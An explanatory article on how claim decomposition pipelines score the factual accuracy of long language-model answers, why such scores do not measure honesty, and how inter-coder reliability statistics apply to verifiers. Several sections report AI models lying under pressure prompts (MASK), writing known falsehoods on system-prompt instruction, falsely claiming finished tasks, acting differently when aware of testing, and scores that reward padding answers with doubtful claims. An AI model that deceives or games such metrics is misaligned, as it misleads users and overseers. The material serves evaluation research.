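# How reliable are claim decomposition pipelines for measuring honesty in long answers?

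## What does a claim decomposition pipeline do?

A claim decomposition pipeline scores the factual accuracy of a long text from a language model. It splits the text into short statements, compares each one with evidence such as a Wikipedia article or a page of search results, and reports the share that the evidence supports. Researchers use the scores to rank and train models, and readers often take a high score as a sign that a model is honest. Most work on the factual accuracy of long answers follows this scheme, according to *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for how complete an answer is.

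Pipelines split long answers into claims because these answers mix truth and error, often within one sentence. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence and found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. If such sentences are labelled "partly supported", people can disagree about what "partly" means. If they are labelled wrong, a sentence with one error gets the same mark as one that is entirely invented. Checking smaller units avoids both problems, or at least moves them elsewhere.

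An invented answer to the question of who Mara Lindqvist was will show the stages:

> "Mara Lindqvist, born in 1931 in Uppsala, was a Swedish chemist and writer. She won the Halden Medal in 1974 for her work on zeolites."

Neither Lindqvist nor the medal exists. Suppose, though, that everything in the answer is true except the year of the medal.

### From answer to verdicts

Extraction comes first. An extractor, which is a language model with a prompt that usually includes worked examples, reads the answer and writes out its claims. A claim is one statement that someone could check on its own. From the two sentences about Lindqvist an extractor might produce seven:

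1. Mara Lindqvist was born in 1931.
2. Mara Lindqvist was born in Uppsala.
3. Mara Lindqvist was Swedish.
4. Mara Lindqvist was a chemist.
5. Mara Lindqvist was a writer.
6. She won the Halden Medal in 1974.
7. She won the Halden Medal for her work on zeolites.

The last two claims are useless to a checker who sees them alone, since "she" could be anybody. Decontextualization rewrites a claim so that it makes sense without the surrounding text, here by replacing the pronoun with "Mara Lindqvist". This rewriting can go too far. In *DNDSCORE*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) give the example of the claim "He was a director", taken from a sentence about influential directors of the 1930s. Adding the context turned it into a claim that Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director. The checker then has to decide whether Tarantino worked in the 1930s, although the original claim was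 only about his profession.

Many pipelines next filter the list to remove statements that can't be checked, such as opinions, advice, hypotheticals and lines of a story, and statements that can be checked but are irrelevant. A filter would keep all seven claims above. If the answer about Lindqvist had also called her prose delightful and mentioned that Uppsala has a cathedral, the filter might drop the first statement as opinion and the second as irrelevant.

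The pipeline then looks for evidence, either by searching a fixed source, such as the Wikipedia article on the person in question, or by sending each claim to a web search engine as a query. Web search covers far more topics, but the next stage may receive little evidence. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *FaStfact* that pipelines commonly pass on only the snippet under each search result, about 20 to 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), without reading the page itself.

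The verifier, a language model or a person, then compares each claim with its evidence and gives a verdict. The best verdict a claim can get is "supported", which is weaker than "true". Min and colleagues deliberately ask whether a source that users consider reliable backs the claim, not whether the claim is true in some global sense. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) defines "supported" more strictly. The evidence must back every part of the claim and contradict none. Otherwise the claim is contradicted or inconclusive.

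When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims in this way, 176 were labeled supported, 135 inconclusive and only 9 contradicted. They then merged "inconclusive" and "contradicted" into "unsupported". An unsupported claim in their metric is therefore usually one for which the search results lacked some or all of the needed information. For Lindqvist, a biography that gives a different year for the medal would make claim 6 unsupported and leave the other six supported. If no retrieved page mentioned the medal, claim 7 would also be unsupported, although it is true.

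### From verdicts to a score

Let T be the number of extracted claims and S the number of supported ones. Factual precision is their ratio:

P = S / T

The Lindqvist answer scores 6/7, or about 0.86. Precision by itself favours saying little, because a model that replied only "Mara Lindqvist was Swedish" would score 1. Many pipelines therefore add a recall term with a target K, the number of supported claims that earns full marks:

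R_K = min(1, S / K)

This is an unusual kind of recall. Nobody draws up a list of what a reader ought to learn about Lindqvist; any K supported claims will do. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two terms, and it is 0 when no claim is supported:

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K)

With K set at 10, the answer has a recall of 0.6 and an F1@10 of about 0.71.

When S is at most K, the formula reduces to 2S / (T + K). Suppose the model could add one more detail about Lindqvist, and the verifier would find it supported with probability p. Adding the detail raises expected precision only if p is higher than the current precision, 0.86, but it raises expected F1@10 whenever p is higher than S / (T + K), which is 6/17, or about 0.35. In general, this second threshold is half the current F1@K, so it is below one half for any answer with fewer than K supported claims. Adding a claim to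 such an answer can therefore raise its expected F1@K even if the claim is more likely to fail the check than to pass it.

The score also depends on the choice of K. The same answer scores 0.92 with K at 6, 0.44 with K at 20 and 0.11 with K at 100, all of which are plausible settings. Song and colleagues set K separately for each type of question, using the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers. This gave 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot requests. A model's score therefore depends partly on how many claims the other models' answers contain. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) adopts their metric but describes K as the median number of supported claims, which is a lower threshold. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) fixes K in advance, at 20 for one set of prompts and 19 for the other.

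A model's overall score is usually the average over its answers, so an answer with five claims counts as much as one with fifty.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Three designs from 2023 and 2024 shaped the current method. The earliest, FActScore, measures only precision. Min and colleagues sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked three systems for a biography of each. Freelancers corrected a machine-made list of the claims in each biography, which the paper calls "atomic facts", and a separate group labelled each claim against English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Biographies suited this test because they consist largely of specific, undisputed statements and Wikipedia covers people well. The labelling cost about $4 per answer, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia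 passages and asks a language model whether each claim is true or false.

The average excludes refusals, so a model can avoid a lower score by declining hard questions. Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, which lowers the score. ChatGPT's labels were 50.0% supported, 27.5% unsupported, 8.3% irrelevant and 14.2% refusals. The published score of 58.3% is 50.0 divided by 85.8, the total without refusals. Excluding irrelevant claims as well would have raised it to about 64.5%.

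FActScore's extractor doesn't replace pronouns with names. This does little harm when the verifier checks claims against a specified person's Wikipedia article, but a web search for "she won the Halden Medal" doesn't identify who "she" is. Jerry Wei and colleagues encountered this problem when they replaced Wikipedia with Google Search in SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), presented in their 2024 paper *Long-form factuality in large language models*. SAFE keeps FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged and adds two steps, each requiring another model call per claim. One resolves vague references, and the other decides whether the claim is relevant to the question. The same paper also introduced F1@K.

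The relevance check sometimes removes relevant claims. Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on five texts, and the check removed 11% of 211 claims. They judged 58% of the removed claims to be relevant. One that seems clearly relevant gave the building dates of a Sicilian castle, in answer to a request for examples of especially beautiful castles. The 58% figure is based on only about 23 claims, and the people judging them were building a competing system.

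VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. Song and colleagues, who developed it, objected that FActScore and SAFE treat everything in a text as checkable, so a simile or a piece of advice counts as an unsupported claim and lowers the score. They define a verifiable claim as a description of a single event or state, with all the modifiers needed to tie it to the real world. The extractor works on one sentence at a time and resolves pronouns, and it is also given the question, up to three sentences before and one after. VeriScore then checks each claim against up to ten Google results. The number of claims it extracts depends on the kind of text, from about two per sentence in biographies to 0.03 in short stories.

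Three human raters compared claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments. They were asked to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims to produce, and the comparison left out SAFE's relevance check. The result shows that VeriScore's filter works as intended, but it is weaker evidence of which design gives the more accurate final score.

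FActScore, VeriScore and SAFE were all still in use in 2026. *It's All Training* (2026), a September paper on training models with synthetic text, applies the FActScore protocol with DeepSeek-V3 as both extractor and verifier. *SERC* (2026) uses FActScore to test a method for correcting errors, and also reports how many facts remain after correction, so that the method can't appear to improve answers just by deleting facts. The hand-labelled ChatGPT biographies from 2023 have become a test set for newer metrics such as *TriQua* (2026). VeriScore is the main metric in *Only Say What You Know* and on the common benchmark that Amatya and colleagues built to compare training methods. SAFE seems to be used mostly for comparison. *ElementCheck* (2026) runs it as a baseline, and Amatya and colleagues compute its F1@100 to reproduce an older result that relied on it.

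Newer systems combine some of the stages, mainly to save time and money. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains a small model to extract and verify all the claims in roughly one pass. *EAVer* (2026) trains a model to group claims, decide when to search, and reuse evidence it has already found, which reduces the number of searches by about 80%.

### The method at a laboratory

Companies that build models use the same scheme. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model that August, describes how the company checks the facts in long answers. The questions come from FActScore and from LongFact, a machine-written set that asks for detailed answers about particular objects and broad concepts. First, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 lists the factual claims in an answer that are relevant to the question. The pipeline then groups the claims into batches of ten and gives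 each batch, with the question and the full answer, to another instance of o3. That instance browses the web, using up to three searches per claim, and marks each claim true, false or unsure.

OpenAI published both prompts, which include most of the stages described above as instructions. Each claim must be a single self-contained sentence with names in place of pronouns. The extractor should skip fiction, list a repeated claim only once, and keep only claims whose subject appears in the question or relates to something that does. A worked example turns two sentences about Barack Obama into six claims. The second prompt guards against extractor errors in a way that the academic designs do not. The verifier also sees the original answer, and if the evidence contradicts the extracted claim but not the answer itself, the claim does not count as a factual error.

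The card reports a claim-level error rate, which is roughly the complement of precision. On that measure, GPT-5's reasoning version made over five times fewer factual errors than o3. The o3 model extracted the claims, verified them and was also one of the models compared. The description does not specify how claims marked "unsure" count towards the rate, which could matter for obscure subjects. OpenAI has since also reported other measures. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for instance, counts responses that contain any error.

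### Where errors can enter

A score from any of these pipelines can go wrong at the split, at the verdict or at the weight.

The split sets T before any claim is checked. The two sentences about Lindqvist could be split into more or fewer than seven claims, which would change the denominator and therefore the score, even if every later verdict were correct. An extractor can also drop a claim, repeat one or garble one while rewriting it.

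The verdict depends on what the search finds and how the verifier reads it. A true claim fails if the evidence is missing, and a false one passes if the source repeats the mistake or the verifier overlooks a mismatch in the year.

The weight is the least visible of the three because it is built into the division. Every claim about Lindqvist counts for one seventh of precision. The wrong medal year, which a reader might copy into an obituary, lowers precision as much as a wrong nationality would, and the model can offset it by adding a few safe claims. Min and colleagues list equal importance among the assumptions behind FActScore, along with two about the verdict: that support is never debatable, and that the source does not conflict with itself. They list no assumption about the split, although the formula divides by the number of claims the split produces.

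## Does counting false claims measure honesty?

Even a pipeline that split answers perfectly, judged every claim correctly and weighted the claims sensibly would measure factuality, which is whether an answer matches the facts. Honesty is whether a model's assertions match its beliefs, including how sure it is. A knowledgeable model that says what it thinks will mostly say true things, so factuality and honesty often go together. A factuality score can stand in for honesty only if the two rarely differ, or differ about equally in every model.

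*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines belief by a model's behaviour, which avoids the dispute over whether language models believe anything. A model's belief is the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. A lie is a statement that differs from that belief and is meant to make someone accept the statement as true. Under these definitions, a model can make false claims and still be honest if it believes them.

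| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The model believes it** | Honest and correct | Sincere mistake |
| **The model disbelieves it** | Lie that happens to be true | Lie that is also false |

A claim pipeline separates the columns of this table (whether a claim is true) but not the rows (whether the model believed it). When the model gave the wrong year for Lindqvist's medal, it may have believed that she won it in 1974, or it may have believed 1976 and written 1974 because the user seemed to expect it. The claim is unsupported either way and lowers the score by the same amount. If the model believed that she came from Lund but wrote Uppsala, it would get full credit, because she did come from Uppsala.

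The table leaves out a case that is probably more common than lying: the model has no settled belief about the date and produces a year to complete the sentence. Whether that is honest depends on the wording. "In 1974" overstates the model's confidence, while "I think in 1974" may not.

### What a list of claims loses

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, defines honesty as including truthfulness (asserting only what the model believes), calibration (expressing the right amount of uncertainty) and non-deception (not creating false impressions). Extracting claims from an answer discards much of the evidence about calibration and non-deception.

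Hedges tend to be the first thing lost when an extractor splits an answer into claims. "I think she won the Halden Medal in 1974, but I'm not certain" easily becomes "Mara Lindqvist won the Halden Medal in 1974". Two models might make the same ten claims, three of them false, with one model hedging exactly those three and the other hedging nothing. If the extractor strips the hedges, both score 0.7, although a reader of the first answer would know what to double-check. Dropping hedged claims from the list isn't an obvious improvement, since a model could then keep its precision high by putting "possibly" in front of anything doubtful. OpenAI's arrangement, in which the verifier also sees the full answer, might keep some hedged claims from being marked false. But the verifier could still mark "I think in 1974" false, since evidence for a different year arguably contradicts that too.

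These metrics also handle refusals poorly. FActScore ignores them, while F1@K gives them 0, the same score as an entirely invented answer. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) show how much this can hide in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*. They asked 14 models 3,000 short questions that the models should struggle to answer from the information they had. The questions were about invented people and places, events after the model's training data ended, very obscure facts, or documents with the relevant value blacked out. They labelled each response as an abstention, a hedge, an unqualified correct answer or an unqualified wrong one.

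Şenol and colleagues published component scores that allow a comparison they don't make. For both GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Haiku, about 20% of the unqualified answers were correct, so a precision score that ignored hedges and refusals would rate the two models equally. But GPT-4o gave an unqualified wrong answer to about 50% of all the questions, and Claude 4.5 Haiku to about 11%. Precision is low partly because half the questions allow no correct answer. Şenol and colleagues also had two people label a sample by hand, and found that the automatic labels exaggerated the differences between models, but the gap between 50% and 11% is unlikely to be only a labelling effect.

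Omissions don't appear in the list of claims. Suppose the Halden committee had later withdrawn Lindqvist's medal because she fabricated her data, and the answer didn't mention it. The seven claims would get the same verdicts as before, and the recall term in F1@K would not change.

Finally, true claims can mislead because of how they are arranged. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) give an example in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. Mike was violent towards his partner, Amy. They broke up, and she later went out with John. If a retelling puts her going out with John first, that seems to have provoked the violence, although every event took place.

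MontageLie, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, contains 1,303 source texts from books and television transcripts, each with one correct summary and four misleading ones. To make the misleading summaries, GPT-4o-mini split the correct one into events, the researchers shuffled them, and the model wrote a summary as if the events had happened in the new order. The difficulty depends on the share of event pairs in reversed order, from 80–90% in the easiest versions to 5–15% in the hardest. Two annotators checked 200 of the misleading summaries and judged that nearly all kept the events intact but changed the meaning.

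Zheng and colleagues scored each metric by AUC-ROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen correct summary above a randomly chosen misleading one. Guessing would achieve 50%, and FActScore reached 50.45%. GPT-4o-mini reached 64.23% when asked to judge each summary as a whole. DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues designed to check the order of events as well as the events themselves, reached 65.25% using the same model. That is almost 15 points better than FActScore but only one point better than having the model judge the whole summary.

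A stronger verifier would not help FActScore here, because the claims the verifier receives are true. The extractor would have to include the order of events in the claims, for example "Mike became violent after Amy went out with John". MontageLie doesn't show how often models mislead in this way unprompted, since its stories were designed to deceive.

Chiang and Lee (2024) tested more ordinary output in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They asked models to write biographies from retrieved passages for 500 names drawn from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. Llama-13b-chat's biography of Dick Hanley combined a swimmer's birth in 1936 with an American football figure's death in 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the biography's FActScore is 100%, even though the man it describes never existed.

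Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, matches each group to the best-fitting Wikipedia article, and checks the whole group against that article alone. Human annotators applied both metrics to 100 biographies from each of three models. ChatGPT scored 98.3% on the original metric and 92.1% on D-FActScore. Llama-13b-chat fell from 94.8% to 78.4% and Tulu, another open model, from 91.9% to 83.2%, so Llama ranked above Tulu on the original metric but below it on D-FActScore. Scores also dropped with automatic labelling of the same biographies, but Tulu was slightly ahead of Llama on both metrics, so the reversal depends partly on the labelling method.

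Nothing suggests that these models were trying to deceive anyone. Llama copied sentences from the retrieved passages without distinguishing which Hanley each one described. So the result is evidence against claim-by-claim checking even as a measure of factuality.

### Testing honesty directly

Ren and colleagues' benchmark, MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), fills in the missing rows of the table by asking about each fact twice. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A human-written pressure prompt sets up a situation in which a false statement would serve some purpose. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure, including requests for fabricated statistics, half-finished drafts that already contain falsehoods, and conversations in which the model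 has already said something false and can stand by it.

The model answers the pressure prompt and, separately, three neutral questions about the same proposition, plus two indirect ones if the proposition has a yes-or-no answer. A judge model converts each response into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. The statement under pressure counts as a lie if it differs from the belief inferred from the other answers. On 150 examples that Ren and colleagues labelled by hand, the automatic result agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time.

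In tests of 30 models in early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, the amount of computation used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy, meaning the truth of the models' beliefs, and −0.60 with honesty. Models trained with more computation tended to know more and, if anything, to lie more when pressed.

MASK also has gaps. Evasive replies don't count as lies, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect honesty score. This matters in practice because none of the models that Ren and colleagues charted, even those with fairly low rates of lying, was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. The benchmark also deliberately leaves out lies of omission. Ren and colleagues tried to build an intention to mislead into the scenarios instead of checking for it in each response. A model that writes a false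 article because it was instructed to may be acting more like a ghostwriter than a liar.

Another way to test honesty is a closed-book test, in which the model answers from memory, without search, and the grader separates wrong answers from abstentions. Anthropic uses one called AA-Omniscience, which covers 41 topics. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention scores 0. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, points on average, which is positive only when p is above one half. Under F1@10, by contrast, adding a claim raised the Lindqvist answer's expected score whenever the claim had better than about a 35% chance of being supported.

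The net score still depends on both a model's knowledge and how often it declines to guess. A model with 60% of its answers right and 3% wrong gets 0.57, and so does one with 75% right and 18% wrong. The second has more knowledge but gives users wrong answers six times as often, and readers can see this only if right and wrong answers are reported separately.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that a model can rank low on one such measure and high on another. The two names refer to a single model, released in September with two levels of safeguards. On MASK, it had a lower honesty rate than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Its closed-book score was 0.57, which was slightly below its predecessor Mythos 5, though within the error bars, and above every other Claude model. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more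 correct answers as well as more incorrect ones.

Anthropic also ran an automated audit, in which other models put each Claude model through about 4,100 investigations and a judge scored its behaviour. The audit covers some things that claim pipelines miss, including failures to mention facts the user would clearly find important. In this audit, the new model was somewhat more honest than earlier ones. It was less likely to make up the contents of files and messages, or to say it had finished a task when it hadn't.

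The fall on MASK came mostly from instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer uses to configure the model. With these instructions, the model was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its reasoning recorded that the claims were false and that the request was "low-harm". Readers could discount the result if they regard such writing as fiction on request, but not if they worry about developers using the model to mislead the public. A factual precision score would rightly penalise the moon-landing text, but it couldn't distinguish knowingly writing false claims from ignorance about the Apollo programme.

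Another weakness of direct tests is that models may behave differently when they recognise one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. It notes that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. It also criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Claim pipelines are probably less exposed to this problem, because a question about a chemist's life looks much the same in a test as anywhere else.

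### Adding belief to claim-level scores

Two methods from 2026 try to measure what a model believes while still using a list of claims. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) is based on the observation that a long answer rarely contradicts itself, because each sentence builds on the ones before. If a model gets a man's profession wrong early on, it may invent a whole career to match. But when asked about the profession in a separate conversation, it gives inconsistent answers.

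Fan and colleagues' method, interrogative uncertainty quantification, uses this. The model writes five long answers to a prompt and splits them into claims. It then turns each claim into up to three short questions and answers those in a fresh session, without the original text. The method estimates how far these short answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. A claim's "faithfulness" is 1 minus the average contradiction. The final uncertainty score combines the unfaithfulness of the claim and those before it with the share of the sampled long answers that support the claim.

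For Lindqvist, the model would have to answer "When did Mara Lindqvist win the Halden Medal?" without a biography in its context. If it answered 1976, 1971 and 1974 on separate tries, that would suggest the confident date in the long answer was a guess. This is close to the neutral questioning in MASK, but applied to every claim and without MASK's pressure prompts.

Fan and colleagues judge their method by how well it separates correct claims from incorrect ones, with GPT-4o checking each claim against a Wikipedia article. Its average AUC-ROC was 0.864 on biographies, against 0.841 for the best existing method they tried, and 0.740 against 0.723 on LongFact's broader topics. These modest gains are in predicting factuality, so they don't establish that the method detects dishonesty. One model does all the splitting, questioning and comparing, and the procedure excludes refusals.

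The other approach is to have the model state its confidence in each claim. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train a model to list its claims before it writes the answer, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The final text keeps only the claims above a chosen threshold and prints the numbers beside them. The numbers restore the hedging in a form that a program can score.

One suitable rule, which Liu and Wang report among their results, is the Brier score. If the stated confidence is p, and z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, the penalty is (p − z)². Giving the wrong medal year with confidence 0.9 costs 0.81, and giving it with confidence 0.3 costs only 0.09. Suppose the model's real confidence is q. Its expected penalty is then

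q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p = q. The model does best by reporting exactly how sure it is. Factual precision gives it no such reason.

In Liu and Wang's experiments, the model's confidence in a claim was a weak but informative signal of whether the claim was correct. On FactBench, a set of varied factual prompts, a correct claim received higher confidence than an incorrect one about 67% of the time, up from 54% for the base model. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but a measure of how well confidence separated correct from incorrect claims fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.676.

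It is also unclear whether the confidence values reflect the model's belief or the verifier's. Liu and Wang used VeriScore to correct the confidence values in their training data, aiming for a high value if a claim was supported, about 0.5 if the evidence was inconclusive and nearly 0 if it was unsupported. A model trained on these values learns to predict the verifier's verdict. For a true claim that search engines cover badly, that prediction would differ from an honest statement of the model's confidence.

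### The case for counting false claims anyway

Counting false claims measures factuality, but it doesn't measure honesty, which depends on what the model believed. Factuality is still worth measuring, because a false claim harms users whether the model lied or was mistaken. Someone who copies the wrong medal year into an obituary has the same problem either way, and factual precision counts the error without any theory of machine belief. But the count doesn't fully capture harm, because a reader who sees "I think in 1974" is more likely to check the year. The cause of an error also affects the remedy. Better search might have corrected a sincere mistake about the year, but it wouldn't help if the model knew the right year and wrote another.

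A more ambitious defence is that models mostly say what they believe, so precision is a fair proxy for honesty. A little algebra shows what this would require. Let h be the share of a model's claims that it believes, a the share of those that are true, and b the share of its other claims that are true. With perfect verdicts, factual precision is

P = h × a + (1 − h) × b

A less honest model can score higher than a more honest one if its beliefs are more accurate. Suppose one model believes every claim it makes and 80% of its claims are true, so it scores 0.80. A second model believes only 90% of its claims. Of those, 95% are true, as are 30% of the rest, so it scores 0.885.

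The defence also undermines itself, because if every model asserted only what it believed, h would be 1 throughout, P would equal a, and the ranking would reflect only knowledge. Precision can track honesty only if the differences in honesty between models outweigh the differences in what they know. The MASK correlations make that doubtful for models of different sizes, although they concern single propositions under pressure rather than long answers to ordinary questions.

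For ordinary questions, Fan and colleagues' faithfulness scores roughly test whether models say what they believe. On LongFact prompts, five models averaged between 0.911 and 0.974, so their long answers mostly agreed with what they said when asked separately. On biographies, the averages ranged from 0.679 for Mistral to 0.927 for GPT. Fan and colleagues suggest that these scores are lower because many of the people are little known. A contradiction isn't necessarily a lie, since the model may have had no settled belief, and the scores rely on each model's estimate of its own contradictions. Still, the assumption that models say what they believe looks weakest for biographies, the kind of text on which FActScore was built.

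Precision is a more reliable proxy for honesty when the model's knowledge stays fixed. If researchers give one model the same questions with and without an instruction to mislead, a and b should change little, and a fall in precision would mostly reflect a fall in h. Leaderboards and system cards usually use these scores to compare different models, which does not hold knowledge fixed.

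## What do content analysts mean by reliability?

Even as a measure of factuality alone, factual precision depends on the verifier's verdicts, and another verifier might have given different ones. Researchers in content analysis, the branch of social research that turns texts into data, have dealt with this problem for decades. They employ people, known as coders, to sort newspaper articles, speeches or interview answers into categories, and then have to show that the results describe the texts and not just the habits of those coders. In a claim pipeline, the verifier is the coder, the claims are the units, and "supported" and "unsupported" are the categories.

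### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

Much of the vocabulary comes from Klaus Krippendorff, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to a program for coding texts, he distinguishes three kinds of reliability.

Stability is whether one coder gives the same documents the same codes on a second occasion. To test a pipeline's stability, researchers can run the same verifier twice on the same claims and count the verdicts that change. Developers can make a language model very stable by turning off most of the randomness in its output, but that stability is little evidence that its verdicts are right. For example, a verifier may misread "nominated for the Halden Medal" as "won the Halden Medal" every time.

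Reproducibility, which Krippendorff also calls replicability, is whether different coders reach the same results when they work independently from the same instructions. Testing this in a claim decomposition pipeline means giving different models or people the same prompt, claims and evidence. The test also detects instability, because a coder whose own judgments vary will sometimes disagree with others.

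Accuracy is agreement with a trusted standard, such as the hand-labelled FActScore biographies. Krippendorff considers it the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, but recommends testing reproducibility because standards are rarely available. If a standard covered all the data, nobody would need to code the data. In claim checking, the standard usually consists of other people's verdicts, so its quality depends on how well those people did their work.

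Some AI benchmarks test more than one of these kinds of reliability. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compares 39 models for use in German public administration, and separately examines how stable each model judge is and how much different judges agree.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

If coders disagree, either some of them are wrong or the categories don't fit the material. Reliability is therefore necessary for validity, but Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), point out that it isn't sufficient, because two coders can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

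Language models can easily share biases, because their developers train them on much of the same text. If many websites have copied the same wrong birthplace for Lindqvist, two verifiers from different companies might both have learned it and accept a weak source that repeats it. They might also both have learned that a page that mentions a person and a prize together usually supports the claim that the person won it.

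If 10 of 100 claims are false, and two verifiers both reject the same 5 false claims and accept the other 95, they agree on every claim. Any agreement coefficient will be perfect, yet both verifiers give a precision of 0.95 when it should be 0.90. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because it removes only the agreement that would arise if the verdicts were unrelated to the claims, and these shared errors depend on the claims. Someone would have to compare the verdicts with a better standard to find the errors.

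The score could also measure the wrong thing even if verifiers judged every claim correctly, as when readers take factual precision for honesty. This problem seems common in AI benchmarks. Dalerci and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks that found low validity overall.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of agreement between two coders is the share of units on which they agree:

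A_o = units on which the coders agree / all units

Some of this agreement would occur even if the coders ignored the texts. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for it:

κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

A_e is the agreement expected by chance. It is calculated by multiplying the share of units that the first coder put in each category by the second coder's share for the same category, then adding up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

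Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. For two coders and two categories, D_o is the share of units on which they differ. D_e is the probability that two codes drawn at random from the pool of all codes would differ.

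Now suppose that two verifiers, A and B, judge the same 100 claims. Each rejects 5, and they reject the same 2.

| | B supports | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A supports** | 92 | 3 | 95 |
| **A rejects** | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **Total** | 95 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on 94 claims, so A_o is 0.94. By chance they would both support a claim with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and both reject it with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so A_e is 0.905. This gives

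κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

For alpha, the pool contains 200 verdicts, 190 of them "supported" and 10 "unsupported". D_o is 0.06 and D_e is 2 × 190 × 10 / (200 × 199), or about 0.0955, so

α = 1 − 0.06 / 0.0955 ≈ 0.37

The 94% agreement is high only because nearly all the claims are supported. If B were a program that marked every claim "supported" without reading it, its agreement with A would rise to 95%, but kappa would fall to 0. The precision scores wouldn't reveal a problem with the original pair either, since both are 0.95 even though the verifiers mostly disagree about which claims are unsupported.

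Percent agreement overstates verifiers' reliability more when nearly all claims are supported, because verifiers then agree more often by chance. In the human check of VeriScore's claims, 55% were supported. Chance agreement is then about 50%, and verifiers who disagreed on 6 claims in 100 would have a kappa of about 0.88. But in Chiang and Lee's study, 98.3% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies were supported. Two verifiers who assigned verdicts at random in that proportion would agree on nearly 97% of claims. Percent agreement therefore becomes less informative as the models being tested become more accurate.

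Kappa and alpha are almost equal in this example because both verifiers reject the same number of claims. They can differ when one coder is stricter, because kappa estimates chance agreement from each coder's own rates, while alpha estimates it from the pooled codes. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, describe two coders who label 100 utterances of "okay" as either acceptance or acknowledgement and agree on 65. If they use the labels at similar rates, kappa is 0.27. If one chooses "acceptance" 75 times and the other 40 times, kappa rises to 0.42, while a coefficient based on pooled codes stays at 0.27.

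In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) consider this a serious fault because a systematic difference between coders can raise kappa. They prefer alpha, which also allows for missing codes, any number of coders, and ordered categories. Artstein and Poesio find that the two rarely differ much in practice, but recommend the pooled kind for testing reliability. Alpha seems the safer choice for a pipeline that pairs a strict verifier with a lenient one.

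### The kappa paradox

Some statisticians see the gap between 94% and 0.37 as a defect of the coefficients. In what they call the kappa paradox, coders agree on almost everything, yet kappa is low because one category is much more common than the other. Di Eugenio and Glass give an example in which two coders agree on 90 of 100 utterances. Kappa is 0.80 if the two categories are equally common, but about −0.05 if one accounts for 95% of the codes. Di Eugenio and Glass would like to say the coders substantially agree in both cases. They suggest also reporting 2A_o − 1, which doesn't depend on how common each category is and equals 0.80 in both cases.

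Medical researchers often face the same difficulty with rare diseases. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) favour another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which gives a low estimate of chance agreement when one category dominates. AC1 is 0.93 for verifiers A and B.

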